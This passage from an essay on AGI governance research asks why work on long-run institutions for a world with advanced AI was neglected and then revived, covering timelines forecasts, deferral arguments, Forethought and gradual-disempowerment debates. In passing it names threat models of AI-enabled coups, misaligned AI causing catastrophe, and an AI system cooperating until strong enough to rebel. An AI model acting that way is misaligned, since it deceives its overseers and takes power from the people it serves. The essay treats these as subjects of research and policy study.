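| A faction uses AI to seize power | Perhaps none | Limits on who can command AI systems | A permanent constitution |
| New weapons | Short | A body able to detect and respond to them | Rules for weapons nobody has invented |
| Rights of digital beings | Years, but early rulings set precedents | A way to revise the first rulings | A full theory of their rights |
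| Resources in space | Until someone can take and defend them | Agreement that seizing them gives no legal title | The final division |
| Sharing AI wealth | Long, if citizens keep political power | Promises made before anyone knows who will win | Exact rates and payments |

The last column looks much like the kind of blueprint Dafoe expected to fail. The column before it consists mostly of temporary rules and ways to keep power divided. The case for deferral therefore supports not having written a constitution in 2020 for a world with AGI, but it is a poor reason to have ignored institutional design.

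Gradual problems may also be harder to fix later than Davidson hoped. Sahoo modelled governments that attend to visible crises and neglect slower, structural ones. These governments lose the capacity to recover by the time they need it, while outdated values become fixed. In simulations, these effects made one another worse. Because Sahoo chose the equations, the results show a way that waiting could fail, but not how likely it is.

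### Why short timelines help both sides

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its timelines for advanced AI in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). All the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a great deal. Before the update, even the author who expected such AI soonest thought it had only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors also now give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

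These dates can support the case for deferral. If capable AI advisers arrive next year, a three-year study of voting rules will finish two years too late, and researchers might do better to spend the year preventing an immediate disaster. Critics can answer that someone will make hard-to-reverse choices before anyone has time to consult those advisers.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why neither side is automatically right. Suppose ten people study institutions today, and good AI advice will let them do a hundred times as much work.

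| | Slow case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|
| Time until good AI advice | 20 years | 1 year |
| Work done in that time | 200 researcher-years | 10 researcher-years |
| Time from good advice to binding choices | 5 years | 3 months |
| Work done in that time | 5,000 researcher-years | 250 researcher-years |
| Share of all work done before the advice | 3.8% | 3.8% |

Everything happens twenty times faster in the fast case, so early work makes up the same small share of the total in both cases. The result changes if the two periods shrink by different amounts. If people could rely on AI advice for only one day before making binding choices, they would get under three researcher-years of work from it, and work from the year before would make up almost four-fifths of the total.

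The argument therefore depends on how long people will have trustworthy advice before they commit themselves. Davidson argued in Forethought's newsletter that recent reasons to expect AGI sooner are also reasons to think an intelligence explosion is more likely. In such an explosion, AI systems that do AI research would produce a burst of very fast progress. That would shorten the time people have to use good advice, which favours early work. But the calculation treats all research as interchangeable, and a hundred times as much analysis wouldn't produce a hundred times as much agreement between governments.

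The AI Futures Project's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab, so its dates could easily be wrong. Still, the size of the revision shows that it is risky to put off the question on the assumption that AGI is decades away. Someone who in 2020 left it to designers in the 2040s may find that the people now in office have to answer it.

### Leicht's case for protecting existing institutions

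Anton Leicht's *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy* defends a similar division of effort without relying on AI advisers. Leicht expects human-level AI to spread through the economy first and superintelligence to follow some years later, if at all. In between, governments could do a great deal to influence whether anyone builds superintelligence, who does, and how safely.

Leicht thinks the effects of superintelligence depend on small technical and political details that nobody knows yet, so he considers much of today's policy work on the subject "bound to miss the point". He thinks earlier proposals of this kind were easy to misinterpret and mostly turned out not to apply. He also expects politicians to take ambitious proposals seriously only after AGI has disrupted ordinary life.

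By then politics may be working badly. AI agents could displace office workers in every region, including wealthy and politically influential people, and the backlash could bring anything from a crackdown on AI to unsustainable social spending. Countries without access to the best systems might attack a rival before it gets further ahead. Legislators who struggled to understand social media would have to regulate something much harder to follow. Leicht would therefore put effort into working with unions and political parties to soften job losses, giving more countries access to advanced AI, and helping governments understand the technology.

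This is sensible advice for anyone who expects several years between AGI and superintelligence. Leicht acknowledges that it doesn't suit people who expect a rapid intelligence explosion, and the AI Futures Project's forecasts make that exception much more important. If the gap lasts only months, governments will have little time to use the capacity they have preserved.

His programme also includes more institutional design than it might seem to. He wants a "well-configured democratic process" that holds policymakers to account, but it is an open question whether a particular process is well configured for very fast change. His argument against detailed rules for superintelligence doesn't count against studying how legislatures could act faster without handing permanent emergency powers to the executive. Such a study would serve his goals and also contribute to research on ideal governance.

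Leicht expects drastic measures to become acceptable suddenly, during a crisis in which many warnings compete for attention. Officials in a crisis tend to use whatever plan is available, as Congress did when it took up the Nunn-Lugar plan, so if no one has prepared careful proposals, they might adopt careless ones. Leicht could reply that an outdated blueprint might be the careless proposal they adopt. Anyone who publishes a design early can reduce that danger by stating which facts it depends on.

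### The cost of looking strange

In 2022 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum defended "AI ideal governance" against charges that it is dangerous, puts people off and doesn't help anyone act. The debate that followed was mostly about the field's reputation, which matters because the field is young and its researchers want to advise governments.

The charge of danger comes from the history of utopias, which the philosopher Karl Popper thought led to violence. The writer answered that a plan for institutions needn't tell people how to live. In an earlier poll by Karnofsky, a utopia built around individual freedom did much better than less liberal ones. A commenter noticed that the most popular utopias also had plenty for everyone, and doubted that people would agree so easily on how to divide limited resources.

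The writer used an example about work to answer the charge that research on ideal governance is useless. People who want AI to take over only dull tasks should encourage systems that work alongside humans, while people who want AI to do everything should look at policies such as a universal basic income. They can't choose between these approaches without some idea of the future they want.

The most damaging criticism was that the research would sound strange. One commenter asked readers to imagine explaining modern society to an educated subject of a medieval monarchy, who would wonder how a country could keep order without a ruler chosen by God. Any detailed account of a world with AGI is likely to sound as odd to an official today, while a paper on preventing an arms race with China can be written without speculating about such a world. The commenter also worried that potential collaborators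 would first hear of the field through a hostile article about its oddest ideas. The writer conceded that the original post had not taken this problem seriously enough.

Another commenter asked how valuable the work was compared with applied AI policy. The writer replied that the post was only meant to show that the approach wasn't irrelevant. So the defence supports having some researchers on the subject, but a critic who wanted just a handful could have accepted nearly all of it.

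The reputational risk also depends on who does the work and how. Historians can study the voting rules of a satellite organisation without embarrassing anyone, and a small separate group can publish stranger ideas without putting every policy institute's reputation at risk. The risk has probably also fallen over time. In 2020 a young think tank that talked about superintelligence might have lost its audience in Washington, but by late 2026 the White House was using the word in executive orders, even if it meant something else by it.

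### Duvenaud's complaint about missing speculation

David Duvenaud, the computer scientist who organised the July 2025 workshop in Canada, thinks experts have been too worried about looking foolish. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of the event, he said there was "basically no plan or positive vision out there". He feared that a room full of experts would make outsiders think someone had the problem under control. He thought nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible path to a world that respects human interests after AGI.

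Duvenaud also thought experts speculate too little, perhaps because speculation "looks relatively amateurish". This is plausible on economic grounds, because people usually do too little of something when they alone bear the risk and others share the benefit. An expert who publishes a rough guess is the only one embarrassed if colleagues laugh at it, but everyone benefits if it starts a useful debate.

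The missing plan is weaker evidence of a blind spot than Duvenaud suggests, because a supporter of deferral would also expect no plan in 2025. His point about speculation is stronger, because rough hypotheses take little effort to produce and other researchers can criticise them immediately.

Duvenaud has also acknowledged a practical reason for the lack of investment. In an online reply, he called gradual disempowerment "much less shovel-ready as a discipline" than work on the danger that an AI system will cooperate until it is strong enough to rebel. He thought work on that danger was still underfunded too. A funder with a fixed budget could agree with him that both are important and still choose the one with more researchers ready to start.

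In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill disagreed with how the movement had made that choice. He argued that the movement would do more good by spreading its people and money more widely across neglected subjects, including AI-enabled coups, gradual disempowerment and the governance of space. He co-founded Forethought, which works on several of these, so he has both a stake in the answer and experience of the work.

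### The exchange under Forethought's launch post

When Forethought announced itself in March 2025, a reader asked whether it would work on plans to prevent gradual disempowerment. A team member replied that this was in scope, but that colleagues disagreed about its value and they were less convinced than some. They gave three reasons: people would probably see the bad scenarios coming and stop them, especially with AI's help; the more likely outcomes might be "alien" rather than bad; and the bad ones seemed particularly hard to steer away from.

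David Krueger, a co-author of the gradual disempowerment paper, disagreed. He thought many people were not seeing the problem coming, including AI safety researchers who had been too optimistic that companies would put safety ahead of competition. He added that foresight would not be enough, because in social dilemmas like these everyone acts in their own interest and all end up worse off. Krueger accused the team member of assuming that somebody else will deal with any real problem. He thought this one was "currently neglected", "could require a lot of work to become tractable", and was important enough to justify the effort.

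Davidson's notes make a more detailed case that people would act in time. Even if human labour became worthless, people would still own capital, and they could tax any wages that AI systems earned. With truthful AI advisers to warn them, the few dozen people who control the leading countries and AI companies should be able to cooperate well enough to keep their power. Davidson guessed that all humans losing power, despite having solved the technical problem of aligning AI, was about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

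This answers Kulveit and colleagues better than it answers Dafoe's original question. A reader who accepts everything in Davidson's notes should worry less about humanity as a whole losing control, but has no reason to care less about ideal governance, because if power ends up with a few dozen people, everyone else still needs institutions that can restrain them.

The suggestion that the outcome might be merely alien raises the question of whether it would be bad. In a comment on Kulveit's forum announcement of the paper, Matthew Barnett argued that a peaceful loss of human power might even be good. He pointed out that aristocrats lost influence through the Industrial Revolution, and people don't generally regard that as bad. But the aristocrats lost their influence to other people. Whether a similar loss by all of humanity would matter depends on what took over and what happened to the people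 who remained. Dafoe's agenda had treated the question of which values to preserve as part of ideal governance, so uncertainty about the answer is a reason to study the subject.

The remaining question is whether anyone can steer these outcomes. Krueger was right that tractability can depend on earlier work, since researchers often have to find the right concepts and data before they can make visible progress. But someone could defend almost any hopeless project the same way. A fair test is whether a small amount of work brings researchers closer to an answer.

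Research on interim arrangements has made progress, as the twenty-hour study of the UN Charter and Forethought's draft treaty showed. Forethought wrote in its launch post that it had found progress "surprisingly tractable", although a new group looking for donors was unlikely to report otherwise. Nobody has made comparable progress on how to force the strongest member of an AGI project to give up power on schedule.

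The team member also said that taking gradual disempowerment more seriously strengthens the case for a single multinational project to develop AGI, because rival companies and countries would otherwise push one another to hand over control. The team member was unsure about that case and open to changing their mind. A long-run question that most people had left for later could therefore change someone's view on one of the most important choices governments face now.

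### How careers could produce neglect without a decision

The lack of research may not reflect a considered conclusion about the question, though both sides tend to assume it does. Suppose ten researchers all agree that one of them should study constitutions for AGI. Whoever volunteers will publish less and struggle to find the next job, so each hopes that somebody else will do it. If nobody volunteers, an outsider might wrongly conclude that all ten think the question is worthless.

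A young academic has good reason to act like this. Political science journals want data, which hardly exist for this subject, and machine-learning conferences usually want experiments. In his note *"Publish or Perish"*, Krueger urged researchers to make their work legible to existing academic communities. That is good advice for anyone who wants readers and jobs, but it is hard to follow on a subject without an established community.

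*A personal take on why you should work at Forethought maybe* describes how Forethought staff read and think, write up a reasonably coherent document, and then collect comments on it. They don't run formal experiments. This can be a good way to find flaws in an argument, but it produces little that a hiring committee could compare with a normal publication record.

There have also been few secure places to work. Forethought modelled itself on the Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy's Worldview Investigations team. Oxford closed the institute in April 2024. Open Philanthropy merged the team into a larger one that ranked global catastrophic risks. Ozzie Gooen later wrote that he had heard the larger team was removed or restructured in mid-2025, though he could find no public announcement confirming it. Even without that report, a graduate student choosing a specialism would have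 noticed how few employers there were.

Incentives can't explain everything, since Bostrom and Dafoe had established positions and could have spent more time on the question. Dafoe, at least, had considered early blueprints and judged them unlikely to be worth the effort. Incentives also partly reflect other people's judgments. A referee who rejects a paper on AGI constitutions for lack of evidence is making much the same judgment as someone who thinks the question can't yet be answered.

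### What the revival of 2025 and 2026 suggests

Each explanation predicts a somewhat different revival.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Good research taste | Researchers return when new facts make the question easier, and start with what can't wait | They concentrated on interim arrangements, but drew on a lot of old evidence |
| Blind spot | A few people make quick progress with material that was available all along | They did so on historical precedents, but not on enforcement |
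| Incentives | Work begins with independent money and established people, then spreads as it becomes respectable | Forethought began with two private donors, and academic venues followed |

The timing of the revival does little to settle whether the earlier neglect was good taste or a blind spot. Interest grew as AGI seemed to come closer, as we would expect if researchers had good taste, but the same change could equally have exposed a blind spot or made the subject more respectable. Funding for all kinds of AI safety work also rose quickly, which could explain some of the growth.

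The research materials are more informative. In 2018, anyone could have read Intelsat's 1964 agreement or the history of the UN Charter, and studying them required no knowledge of large language models. If researchers had been waiting for better information, their first results should have relied on it more heavily. This is the clearest sign of a blind spot, and the case for deferral never justified postponing this kind of work.

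There is also good evidence that incentives played a role. Few of the political scientists who told Dafoe that the project was important took it up. Some may have been polite, but they would probably have been less encouraging if they had thought the question unanswerable. When Forethought started, it planned to stay small, publish mainly on its own website, and let senior researchers choose their own questions, which removed several of the usual career obstacles.

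Academic interest then grew. Collins's *A gradual disempowerment reading list* includes at least five works from 2025, one of them in an academic journal. The Schwartz Reisman Institute scheduled a second workshop for December 2025, alongside the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, with speakers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, lists Sahoo's paper on governance after AGI. Each of these makes the subject a little safer for graduate students to work on, whether or not its questions have become easier to answer.

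The case for good research taste is strongest on the question of a permanent constitution. When researchers returned to the subject, they had more money, a clearer view of who was building AI and fewer worries about sounding strange, but most of them still left that question for others to answer later.
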